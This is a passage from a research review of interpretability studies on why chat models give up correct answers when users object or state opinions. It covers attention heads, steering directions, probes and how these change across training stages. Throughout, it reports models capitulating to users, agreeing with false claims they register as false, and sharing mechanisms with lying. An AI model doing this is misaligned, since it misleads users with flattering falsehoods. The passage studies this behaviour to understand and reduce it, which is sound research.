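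When the user only objected, Llama changed 38.6% of the answers it reliably got right, compared with 10.7% for Mistral and 0.8% for Gemma. Llama's rate is higher than the 32.8% it showed when the user stated an opinion in the first turn, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the low correlation. Chen and colleagues report a largely distinct set of heads in Mistral too, though Mistral gave in much less often. Gemma produced only 12 usable examples, too few to study its heads. The evidence for pushback heads therefore comes from two chat models, mainly Llama.

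Gemma's low rate is surprising because Gemma-3-4B abandoned about 40% of its correct answers under the same objection in the test by Genadi and colleagues. Gemma-3-4B is smaller and newer, but the tests also differ. Chen and colleagues took the next letter after a fixed opening as the new answer, whereas Genadi and colleagues let the model write its own reply, which often began with an apology. A changed answer follows naturally from an apology, so in ordinary conversation some of the heads involved may respond to the model's own apology rather than to the user's objection.

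### Evidence that the heads suppress the original answer

Chen and colleagues propose that the pushback heads suppress the original answer. If so, the output of these heads should identify that answer after the user objects. The researchers trained probes on each head's output and found that several heads strongly encoded the original answer in the second turn.

However, a head can encode an answer without suppressing it. By the second turn, the conversation contains the model's first reply, so any head that attends to that reply could pass the probe test. The first-turn prompt stops just before the answer, so a difference between the turns may arise because the answer is now in the text, rather than because the user expressed doubt.

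The patching result also shows that the heads' second-turn output reduces the original answer's lead over the new one, but the score doesn't show whether the original answer falls or the new one rises. Chen and colleagues ablated the opinion heads but report no such test for the pushback heads, so suppression remains an inference from probes and patching. A direct test would ablate the pushback heads and record the logits of the original answer and its rivals separately.

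Gupta and colleagues' circuit study provides some causal evidence about how a challenge changes a model's answer. In their two-turn test, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 37% of its correct answers after a challenge and Gemma-2-2b gave up 36%. When the researchers blocked attention to the challenge and to the fixed assistant reply that followed it, in six layers chosen in advance, the rates fell to 0% and 1%. Blocking attention to the same text in six random layers left the rates unchanged. The challenge must therefore affect the answer through attention in the chosen layers, but the experiment doesn't show which heads are responsible or how much of the effect comes from the assistant's reply.

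The researchers also patched the heads they had found using misleading cues, such as a stated opinion. This reversed 75% of the changed answers in Gemma and 44% in Llama, compared with at most 3% for random heads. The Llama figure fell short of the 50% threshold they had set beforehand. All of Llama's effect came from the heads that write the answer, and none from the heads that attend to the letter named in a cue. This agrees with the findings of Chen and colleagues, since a late stage that writes the answer could serve both kinds of objection even if different early heads influence it.

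Models' behaviour also suggests that giving in to different kinds of objection has some shared cause. Blank and colleagues compared objections that only called the answer wrong with similar ones that named an alternative. Naming an alternative made every model give in more often, but the models' ranking by how often they gave in stayed mostly the same. Differences in how firmly the models hold to their answers could also produce this pattern.

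### Apologising and changing the answer

The first search for heads that respond to an objection focused on apologies. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied three sizes of Llama-2 Chat and one Mistral chat model. This team is different from the one that identified the opinion heads. When challenged with the objection that Sharma and colleagues used, Llama-2-13B Chat wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.9% of questions and changed 81% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

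The experiment used path patching, which replaces one head's output while holding the other components at their original values, so it measures only the head's direct effect on the model's output. The replacement came from a conversation in which the user said "I do think that is true, are you sure?" The score compared the logit of "Apologies", which began a typical concession, with that of "Yes", which began a refusal to change.

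About 4% of the heads in Llama-2-13B had a noticeable effect. The strongest, in layer 31, changed the score by 5.1%, and another, in layer 16, by 3.8%. At the last position before the reply, the 64 strongest heads placed an average of 46% of their attention on the challenge and the markers after it, compared with 15% for the other heads.

Next, the researchers knocked out the heads one after another by replacing each head's output with its average over conversations in which the user agreed. The rate of apologies fell from 100% to 18%. Accuracy after the challenge rose from 30% to either 40% or 44% (the paper gives both figures). This accuracy counts both correct answers the model kept and wrong answers it corrected, so it doesn't show how many capitulations the knockout prevented.

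The conversation with an agreeing user is a better control than the one in the later study of pushback heads. It contains the model's first answer and a question about its certainty, as does the conversation with an objecting user, so the main difference is whether the user objects. However, a measure of direct effects will miss early heads that act through later ones, and the score is based on the first word of a reply rather than the answer.

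Models can apologise without changing their answer. In one example from Genadi and colleagues, an altered Gemma-3-4B apologised and then repeated its correct answer that *T. rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*. The unaltered model apologised in the same way but changed its answer. The heads that promote an apology may differ from those that make the original answer less likely, even though models usually apologise and change their answer together.

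### Probing and steering the response to doubt

That example comes from a steering experiment, in which researchers add a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. Genadi and colleagues first trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model gave up a correct answer from those in which it kept one. In Gemma-3-4B, the best residual stream probe, at layer 15, was 99.6% accurate, and the best MLP output probe, at about layer 10, was 97.3% accurate. Probes on attention heads were highly accurate for only a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers.

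The paper illustrates the two classes with complete dialogues, including the model's second reply. If the probes had access to activations from that reply, they could reach such high accuracy by recognising an apology or a changed answer, even if the model's decision is hard to predict beforehand.

For steering, the researchers took the probe's direction $w$ and shifted the activation $h$ to

$$h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\|w\|},$$

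where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\sigma$ is a scale factor. A negative $\alpha$ moves the activation away from capitulation. The table gives the share of correct answers that each model abandoned on TruthfulQA.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
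| Random direction in MLPs | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the attention heads worked best in both Gemma and Llama. In Llama, steering with the MLP and residual-stream probes worked no better than steering in a random direction, even though these probes were highly accurate in Gemma and their accuracy reached a similar peak in Llama's middle layers.

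But the result for Gemma is weak. The published percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If so, Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The numbers for Llama would be 44 of 85 without steering, 38 of 89 with a random direction and 21 of 84 with the probe's direction, which is much stronger evidence.

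The accuracy of Gemma's second answers still rose from 42.6% to 53.6%. Based on the published rates, a little under half of this gain came from keeping more correct answers and the rest from correcting more wrong ones. Steering therefore seems to have improved Gemma's response to a challenge in more ways than making it keep its first answer. In Llama, the whole gain came from keeping correct answers.

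The effect was smaller on other questions. With the same settings, capitulation in Gemma fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU and barely changed on ARC. In Llama it fell by 5 points on MMLU and 7 on ARC, but random directions also reduced it by about 2 points on each.

Genadi and colleagues then compared the 32 Gemma heads with the highest probe accuracy to the 32 with the lowest. While the model was writing its apology and second answer, the high-accuracy heads attended mainly to the user's disagreement and the apology, whereas the low-accuracy heads spread their attention over the whole conversation. They suggest that steering works by reducing the weight given to the disagreement. But steering adds a vector to a head's output and doesn't directly change where that head attends. The attention measurements also start after the apology has begun, so they can't show what led the model to apologise.

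Capitulation also doesn't look like a simple lack of truthfulness. The researchers steered Gemma along a direction, taken from earlier work, that makes answers more truthful. Its first and second answers both became more accurate, but it abandoned correct answers at the same rate as before. Within individual heads, this direction and the capitulation direction had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, and the two directions shared about a third of their 32 strongest heads.

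### Training a few heads to hold firm

Chen, Huang and colleagues used their findings to train models not to give in. Their method, which they call pinpoint tuning, fine-tunes only the strongest heads (64 in Llama-2-13B) and freezes the rest of the network. In the training examples, the assistant kept its correct answers when challenged but apologised for wrong ones and corrected them.

After pinpoint tuning, Llama-2-13B kept 87% of its correct answers when the user objected, up from 19%. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same examples raised the share to 84% but reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 34% to 25%. Pinpoint tuning raised GSM8K accuracy slightly, to 35%.

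When 64 randomly chosen heads were tuned instead, the model kept 74% of its correct answers on average over five attempts, which is about four-fifths of the improvement from tuning the selected heads. The success with the selected heads therefore doesn't show that they contain the mechanism of capitulation. Fine-tuning can apparently change a model's response to objections from many places in the network, including places that had little to do with the original behaviour. The same could be true of preference optimisation, in which case the heads that training changed and the heads that carry out capitulation in the finished model would be different sets.

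On the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, pinpoint tuning lowered agreement with the user only from 83% to 81%. A drop this small would be expected if the model used largely different heads when a user only objects and when a user states an opinion. But the training examples also dealt with facts rather than opinions, so the model may have failed to apply what it learned to a new kind of question.

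Chen, Huang and colleagues repeated the path patching after tuning and found that the five strongest heads had lost much of their influence. The effect of the head in layer 16, for example, fell from 3.8% to 0.6%. This comparison shows that training can weaken an existing response to objections. But the researchers started from finished chat models and chose both the heads and the training examples to reduce capitulation, so the result can't show how the response arose.

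### The missing comparison across training stages

No published study appears to have compared the heads involved when a user only objects across the base, SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints of one model, which would be the most direct test of whether preference fine-tuning adds new structure. The base-model comparison by Chen and colleagues covers only cases where the user asserts an answer, and Gupta and colleagues followed heads through training only for cues that point to a particular answer.

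OLMo-3-7B and Tülu-3-8B would be good models for the experiment. Their capitulation rates move in opposite directions during DPO, so the heads that cause capitulation should change differently in the two. Researchers would first need to confirm that these trends hold when the user only objects. The rates from Blank and colleagues average over 11 challenges, some of which cite an expert, a textbook or research and so give the model a reason to reconsider.

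Every checkpoint would receive the same four-option questions, limited to questions that all the checkpoints answer correctly. After the model's first answer, the user would object without giving a reason in one conversation, and in the other would agree and ask whether the model is sure, as in the control used by Chen, Huang and colleagues. Both conversations contain the model's first answer, so patching each head from the agreeing conversation into the objecting one would isolate the head's response to the objection.

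The researchers would record the change in the original answer's logit separately from the changes in the other answers' logits. They should do this for every question, including those where the model keeps its answer. An SFT model that rarely gives in would change few answers, but the objection may still lower the correct answer's logit on the other questions. Choosing the heads on one half of the questions and measuring them on the other half would avoid exaggerating their strength in the checkpoint used to find them.

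Testing the base model takes extra care because it may not treat the objection as part of a conversation. Gupta and colleagues tested this without training by placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before a question. The Llama-3.1-8B base model then followed misleading cues on 69% of a set of questions on which a chat model had given in, up from 22%. The same text without chat roles did not increase the influence of the cues. Placing similar turns before a bare objection might reveal a response that an unfamiliar format had hidden.

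If the pushback heads in OLMo-3 lowered the original answer's logit by 0.5 after SFT and by 2 after DPO, preference optimisation would have amplified an existing mechanism. If the heads already encoded the original answer after SFT but ablating them had no effect until after DPO, it would be more likely that later layers had begun to use an existing signal. Transplants between the two checkpoints could help distinguish these cases. An effect that no rescaling of the SFT model's signals could reproduce would suggest a new computation.

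Some changes in the heads might still be general effects of DPO, unrelated to capitulation. Blank and colleagues have already trained a pair of models that could distinguish the two kinds of change. Both started from the OLMo-3 SFT checkpoint and used the same pairs of replies, but the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected replies for one of them. One model gave in on 35% of questions and the other on 0.6%. Heads that cause capitulation should become stronger in the model that gave in more often and weaker in the other, while a change that appears in both is probably a general effect of the training.

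## Directions for giving in, in base and post-trained models

The difference between giving in and holding firm may also appear as a direction in the residual stream. Researchers can extract a direction from any checkpoint without first finding the heads behind it, which makes checkpoints easier to compare. Two studies from 2026 that made such comparisons reached opposite conclusions. One found that post-training largely shapes the directions for following misleading cues. The other found that a sycophancy direction forms almost at the start of pretraining and still works after every later stage. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies extracted their directions from very different contrasts.

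### One vector as a probe and a steering tool

Gupta and colleagues extracted directions for the seven misleading cues from their flip-rate tests. Among the questions that a chat model answered correctly without a cue, a question counted as flipped if the model moved to the option named by the cue, and as resisted if the model kept the right answer. The direction is the difference between the average activations in the two groups, scaled to length 1:

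$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{flipped}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}}}{\|\mu_{\text{flipped}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}}\|}.$$

Every prompt in both groups contains a cue, so the presence of a cue alone can't produce the difference. But the groups contain different questions, and the model was probably less confident from the start in the answers it changed. The direction may therefore encode the model's uncertainty as well as the cue's influence.

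As a probe, the vector $d$ gives each new activation $h$ the score $h \cdot d$, and a higher score means that $h$ looks more like the flipped group. The same vector can also steer the model by changing the activation to $h - \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Work on Llama 2 popularized steering with a difference of means. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, credit Rimsky and colleagues with showing that this method can steer sycophancy. In early experiments from 2023, the steering vector came from pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies to opinion questions. Adding it to Llama-2-7B Chat made the model agree more readily with users' misconceptions, and steering also changed how truthful the base model was. A base model can therefore respond to a sycophancy vector before any post-training, but this doesn't show that the base and chat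 models use the same direction when they give in without steering.

### Seven cues in five chat models

Gupta and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the prompt and joined those of all layers into one vector, which has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. For each cue, they computed a direction on each of four datasets, averaged the directions from three of them and tested the average on the fourth. The table gives the average scores for the chat models and the effect of steering.

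| Chat model | AUROC, all cues | AUROC, stated opinion | Flipped answers corrected | Resisted answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 7.4% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.87 | 20.1% | 94.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 | 0.84 | 14.6% | 97.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.76 | 13.2% | 90.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.76 | 0.88 | 15.7% | 92.8% |

In all 116 combinations of cue, dataset and model, the direction scored higher than random directions, which had an average AUROC of about 0.5. The cues didn't point to every letter equally often, so a direction could have scored well by predicting particular letters. When the researchers balanced the letters in both groups, the average AUROC changed by at most 0.04 in any model.

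The signal was strongest between 55% and 74% of the way through each network. In Llama it peaked at layer 17, about where Chen and colleagues found that the model begins to retrieve its answer. The direction therefore probably captures how strongly the model favours the cue's option as it chooses. It may reveal little about the earlier heads that bring the user's opinion to that position.

For each model, Gupta and colleagues chose the steering strength that corrected the most flipped answers while preserving at least 90% of the resisted ones. Steering along random directions at the same strength corrected fewer than 5% of the flipped answers. When the prompt contained no cue, the steered models kept 94% to 98% of their correct answers.

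These corrections show that the direction has a modest causal effect. Stronger steering corrected 29% of Llama's flipped answers but did more damage to the answers in which Llama had resisted the user. Patching four opinion heads in Llama eliminated most sycophantic answers, but patching has the advantage of a matching prompt for each question, while steering applies one fixed vector to all of them.

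Like the flip-rate tests, these tests don't cover cases where the user simply objects to an answer. The dataset's "Are You Sure" prompts already include a full retraction by the assistant, so they don't suit a test based on a single answer letter. The results therefore can't show whether post-training created a direction for dropping an answer in such cases.

One of the seven cues does involve an earlier answer. The researchers inserted a fabricated assistant turn that chose a wrong option, and measured whether the model repeated that choice. A model that follows this cue is sticking to what appears to be its own earlier answer, which is almost the reverse of capitulation. The cosine between the direction for this cue and the direction for a stated opinion ranged from −0.25 in Llama to 0.40 in Gemma. Two cues that both pull a model towards a given letter can evidently have quite different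 directions, so a direction for deference would not be a safe substitute for one for capitulation.

### Searching base models with borrowed labels

Four of the five base models rarely followed the cues, which left too few flipped prompts to average. Gupta and colleagues therefore gave the base model the same prompts as the chat model, grouped the base model's activations by whether the chat model had flipped or resisted, and computed a new direction from those activations. As before, they tested it on a held-out dataset.

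Such a probe could succeed without detecting any effect of the cue. If the chat model flipped mostly on difficult questions, a probe might separate the groups by difficulty. The researchers repeated the procedure on the same questions without the cue and subtracted the result:

$$\text{cue signal} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{with cue}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{without cue}}.$$

The average signal was between +0.01 and +0.09 in the four base models that rarely flipped. It was statistically significant in Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2 but not in Mistral. Qwen2.5, the base model that often follows cues, had a signal of −0.03, not distinguishable from zero.

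The average combines cues with very different signals. The signal was +0.17 for a stated opinion but averaged +0.03 for the other five cues, which included irrelevant facts and wrongly labelled examples. Base models therefore register a user's suggestion in a way that partly predicts whether the chat model will follow it.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning amplifies the signal three- to fivefold and changes its direction. But for the base models they subtract the score without the cue, whereas for the chat models they subtract only the score of a random direction, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Some of the chat models' larger signal may reflect how firmly they held each answer, since Yao and colleagues found that firmness explains most of the variation in which answers flip.

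It is fairer to compare how far each score is above the chance level of 0.5. For a stated opinion, the probe scored 0.83 in the chat models and 0.70 in the base models, so the margin above chance was about three-fifths as large in the base models. For the other five cues, the scores were 0.73 and 0.54, so the base models' margin was only about a sixth as large. The evidence that post-training shaped the direction is much stronger for distracting facts and misleading examples than for users' opinions.

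Even three-fifths may be an underestimate. The labels came from the chat model and mark the questions on which it changed its answer, but a base model with the same mechanism might change its answer on different questions. The conversational format of the prompts may also have failed to activate a mechanism that works in plain text.

Qwen2.5 followed enough cues for the researchers to build directions from its own answers. Steering along these directions corrected 5.5% of the flipped answers, about seven times as many as steering along a random direction. A base model can therefore have an effective direction for following cues, although Qwen2.5 may have acquired it from chat-model text in its pretraining data.

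### What a cosine of 0.04 to 0.10 can show

Gupta and colleagues also compared the base models' directions with the chat models' directions. The average cosine was between 0.04 and 0.10 in four families and 0.19 in Qwen2.5. At first sight, these values are both tiny and far above chance. If two vectors of $n$ entries point in random directions, with no direction more likely than another, their cosine has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the joined activations of Llama this is

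$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{131{,}072}} \approx 0.003,$$

so a cosine of 0.04 would be more than ten standard deviations from zero.

Real activations, however, vary mostly along a small number of directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that their activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had fewer than 100 effective dimensions, although each vector had 8,192 entries. Random directions in a space of 100 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the activations in the other study have similarly few effective dimensions, unrelated directions could easily have a cosine of 0.04 to 0.10.

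The ordinary cosine can also be misleadingly low. It gives every dimension equal weight, including thousands along which the activations hardly vary and which therefore hardly affect a probe's scores. Ying and colleagues corrected for this with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}.$$

They trained probes to separate true from false statements of one type and tested them on other types. The corrected cosine between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on facts about the world, even though its ordinary cosine with the probe trained on those facts was near zero.

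Gupta and colleagues found a similar case. In Llama's chat model, directions for the same cue from different datasets had an average cosine of 0.47, while directions for different cues averaged 0.07. The base and chat directions are therefore about as dissimilar as the directions for two different cues within one model. Yet when the researchers steered against one cue with another cue's direction, they corrected 22% of the flipped answers, compared with 29% using the cue's own direction and less than 1% using a random one.

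Steering thus kept about three-quarters of its effect even with a cosine near zero. Gupta and colleagues didn't steer with the base models' directions, so it is unknown whether these would also work in the chat models. For refusal, Du and colleagues found that a direction can transfer despite a very low cosine. The way the comparison was made also tends to lower the cosine, whatever post-training did. Most of the cues left almost no signal in the base models, so the base directions for those cues are largely noise. The published average combines these cues with the stated opinion, for which the match may be closer.

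### OLMo-2's direction after supervised fine-tuning

Gupta and colleagues had OLMo-2 checkpoints from every stage of post-training and could sort the prompts for each checkpoint by that checkpoint's own answers. After SFT, when the model had already begun to follow cues often, the directions had an average AUROC of 0.755 on held-out datasets, compared with 0.759 in the final model. The SFT directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with the final ones.

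This cosine is high even compared with those between directions for a single cue within one model. About 69% of the final direction's squared length ($0.83^2$) lies along the SFT direction. Some of the remainder is probably noise, and some comes from the two checkpoints flipping on different questions. The direction already existed before DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage, though they may have adjusted it.

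The result covers only one model lineage and only cues that point to a particular answer. Within those limits, it is more relevant to preference optimisation than any comparison between a base model and a chat model. If post-training gave OLMo-2 new structure for deference, most of it was in place before preference training.

### A sycophantic character from early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for a sycophancy direction much earlier in training. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from each of 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Because a base model has no assistant role, the researchers prompted each checkpoint to continue stories about a man named Alex.

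For sycophancy, one description made Alex a compulsive pleaser who drops his opinions when he senses disagreement, and the opposite description made him intellectually honest. Each story then put him in a situation, such as a friend asking whether a business idea was as brilliant as the friend believed. Another language model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only coherent ones that clearly showed the intended trait. They averaged the activations over the generated words and subtracted the honest average from the sycophantic one.

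The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after roughly 13 billion tokens. By 21 billion tokens, adding the sycophancy vector clearly changed how the model continued new stories. Random vectors of the same size did not increase sycophancy, and neither did vectors made from the same continuations with shuffled labels. This supports the claim that the original vectors carry information about the trait. They may have formed earlier, but the method can only find them in a checkpoint that already writes coherent text.

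Next, the researchers added vectors from pretraining checkpoints to the SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo-3. Even vectors from the first 100 billion tokens made these models more sycophantic, and those from later checkpoints generally worked better. Results were similar in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Post-training therefore preserved a direction formed much earlier, and later components still responded to it.

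The vector also changed considerably during pretraining. Across the four traits, the cosine between the earliest vectors and those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. The vector also depended on how the researchers elicited the trait. For evil, vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories at the same checkpoint had cosines below 0.5 with one another, although each steered the model effectively in all three formats. If two methods applied to one checkpoint can give such different vectors, a low cosine between checkpoints is weak evidence that training replaced a representation.

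Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and "post-training only tunes its volume". Their experiments support the first claim for the character of Alex, but they don't show that a chat model uses this vector when it abandons a correct answer. The researchers added the vector to make models more sycophantic. To show that giving in depends on it, they would have needed to remove it from a model that was giving in to a user and check whether the correct answer returned.

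It is also unclear how much the early vector has to do with changing one's mind. In one published example from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, a manager asks Alex whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. With the vector added, the continuation describes happy clients who smile at Alex and love him. The judge scored this 79 out of 100 for sycophancy, but the passage reads more like general warmth than like Alex suppressing his opinion.

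### Agreement and praise along different directions

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether agreement and praise share a direction in finished chat models. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the models could answer. A user might claim that 18 − 12 = 5, and the reply might repeat the claim, praise the user, do both or do neither. Other prompts contained correct claims, so the researchers could compare sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement. They computed a difference of means for each kind of agreement and for praise.

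In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to separate at around layer 10, and by layer 25 their cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Whether the two kinds of agreement appear to share one mechanism therefore depends on which layer is measured.

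Steering could also change one behaviour largely independently of the others. Adding the vector for sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged across layers, and the rate of the more affected of the other two behaviours by 1.0. The pattern was similar in a smaller Qwen model and in Llama-3.1-8B, though steering praise in Llama also affected agreement somewhat. On harder questions based on common misconceptions, steering was less selective but still mainly affected the target behaviour.

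However, sycophantic agreement in these datasets always produces a false statement, while genuine agreement always produces a true one. Their separation in later layers may therefore partly reflect a general distinction between true and false statements, not just the model's reason for agreeing. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

They also tested steering on a benchmark in which users press a false assumption over several turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement, using a direction extracted from the benchmark's own dialogues, made the model give way about a quarter of a turn earlier on average. Steering along the genuine-agreement direction had almost no effect. This test comes closer to measuring capitulation than most work on directions does, but the shift is small and was measured in one chat model.

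The results help explain why broad sycophancy vectors work. If the examples used to build a vector combine flattery with false agreement, their average will have a component along each direction, so adding the vector will increase both behaviours. The vector from the stories about Alex is probably such a mixture. A chat model might learn the flattery component in pretraining and most of the component for abandoning facts later, but the combined vector would still steer it towards sycophancy.

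### How post-training moves false agreement

Ying and colleagues compared sycophantic falsehoods with other falsehoods in base and chat models. Their sycophancy prompts gave the user a biography, such as that of a physics professor at Stanford, and an opinion about a science question. In the sycophantic cases, the model abandoned the answer it gave when the prompt included no opinion and agreed with the user. In the honest cases, the user favoured the model's own answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the user in both groups, so the groups differ in whether it changed its answer to do so.

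The researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on these sycophantic cases. The probes scored an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. In the 70B chat model, a probe trained on every kind of statement, including the sycophantic cases, still worked well on all of them. Post-training therefore moved sycophantic falsehoods away from other falsehoods without eliminating the directions they share.

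Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. They show that both changes accompany post-training, but they don't test whether one causes the other. In Qwen2.5, the shift appeared only when they constrained the probe's weights more strongly, so its size depends on how one fits the probe. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning.

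The shift in direction is compatible with shared components, because the same attention heads can write different vectors in different contexts. Such a change would count as redirection or a context switch. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that sycophancy and lying use the same small set of attention heads and that probes trained on sycophancy transfer to lying.

### How one model can yield both answers

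The four studies use the word sycophancy for different contrasts.

| Study | First group | Second group | Stages compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | A cue changes the model's correct answer | The correct answer survives the cue | Base and chat, plus SFT and DPO in OLMo-2 |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | A character tells people what they want to hear | The character is honest | Pretraining, SFT, DPO and final model |
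| Ying and colleagues | The model agrees with the user against its own answer | The user favours the model's own answer | Base and chat |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | The model repeats a user's false claim | Replies that don't do so | Chat models only |

A toy model shows how one network can give evidence for both inheritance and change. Suppose that the activations have two relevant dimensions. The first represents a character who wants to please, and the second represents a lean towards the user's answer. In the base model, the difference between giving in and holding firm is (3, 0). Post-training leaves the first part alone and adds a large second part, so the difference becomes (3, 30). The cosine between the two directions is then

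$$\frac{3 \times 3}{3 \times \sqrt{3^2 + 30^2}} \approx 0.10.$$

A researcher who compared these directions would conclude that post-training had reshaped them almost completely. Another might extract a direction from stories about eager and honest characters, which differ only in the first dimension, and find the same direction in both models, with a cosine of 1. The base model's vector could then be used to steer the chat model. Both measurements would be correct, but neither would show whether the lean towards the user's answer was a new computation or a stronger response to a signal already in the base model.

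Steering has a similar limit. If a vector from the base model works in a chat model, the chat model can still respond to it but may normally give in for another reason. Results from OLMo-3 give some reason to suspect this. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the sycophancy vector had less effect after DPO than after SFT, and they describe DPO as the stage that suppresses the trait. Yet Blank and colleagues found that capitulation in OLMo-3 rose at that same stage. An inherited vector that loses influence as capitulation rises is a poor explanation for the rise, although the two studies used different prompts and DPO could have made the model harder to steer for unrelated reasons.

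## Whether the model still registers the error after its behaviour changes

Suppose a user tells a chat model that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks whether that is correct, and the model says yes. The model may have failed to notice the mistake, or it may have represented the claim as false in its activations and agreed anyway. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), Manav Pandey calls the first explanation "blind agreement" and the second "registered-but-overridden", and argues for the second.

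If a model registers errors equally well before and after training that makes it agree less, the training must have changed how the model uses that information. Pandey reports this pattern in several pairs of checkpoints. This might suggest that preference optimisation leaves the mechanism for giving in to users in place, but only if the persisting error signal is part of that mechanism.

### Heads that respond to false claims

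Pandey tested twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and a later release of one of them. In the first task, a user gave an answer to a trivia question and asked, "Am I correct?" The answer was right in half of the prompts. In the second task, the model judged whether a plain statement was true or false. The two tasks used different facts. Every prompt had a single turn, so the results concern deference, not capitulation.

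Each attention head received a score in each task for how much its output depended on whether the claim was false:

$$\text{score} = \big\| W_O\,(\bar v_{\text{false}} - \bar v_{\text{true}}) \big\|.$$

Here $\bar v$ is the head's output at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the false or the true claims, before the matrix $W_O$ maps it into the residual stream. In a model with $N$ heads, Pandey took the $\sqrt{N}$ highest-scoring heads for each task. Two random sets of that size would share about one head.

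Both tasks shared 13 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 57 of the top 72 in Llama-3.1-70B. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. The overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell to 5 of 15 when the second task no longer involved judging correctness, so these heads don't respond equally to all differences between prompts.

The score measures how much a head's output changes, but not whether the change affects the answer. To test that, Pandey patched heads one at a time in three of the smaller models. The two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, which is still more than the 0.2 expected by chance.

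Chen and colleagues object that this method probably selects heads that track truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. Both kinds of prompt in the first task contain an opinion, so the subtraction cancels a head's general response to opinions and leaves its response to the opinion being false. The scores also don't depend on whether the model agreed with the user. A large overlap is unsurprising because both lists rank heads by how they respond to falsehood.

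A third task tests the link with lying better because it compares instructions to lie with instructions to be honest. Its overlap with the first task was lower than before in six of the seven models tested. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was 6 of 15.

### Why silencing these heads makes the model agree more

Pandey then set the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. Agreement with false claims rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Removing opinion heads instead reduces giving in.

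The two results are compatible if the two groups of heads push the reply in opposite directions. For example, if a user proposes hydrogen in the helium question and asks whether that is correct, the user's opinion might add 2 logits to "yes" while the signal that the claim is false adds 3 to "no", so "no" wins by 1. Without the opinion heads, "no" would win by 3. Without the error signal, "yes" would win by 2. On this reading, the heads that Pandey silenced restrain agreement, and other components produce it.

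Pandey nevertheless concludes that the heads that detect a false statement also drive agreement with it. One experiment seems to support this, but it is poor evidence of what the heads do in an intact model. Pandey switched off every attention head, then restored the shared heads a few at a time. With a single head restored, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, agreed with 41% of false claims, compared with 1% when intact. But a model with almost no working attention can hardly process the question it is answering.

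Gemma's steady accuracy on true-or-false judgements shows that silencing the heads didn't damage the model's knowledge. But other components must be able to supply information about falsehood when the model judges a plain statement, or its accuracy should have dropped. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that the shared heads help the model act on an error when it replies to a user.

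Even this claim doesn't hold in every model. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every false claim in the test, and silencing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions stayed at 50%. A model that gave the same answer to every question would get that score on a balanced test, so the result doesn't show that silencing the heads preserved any knowledge.

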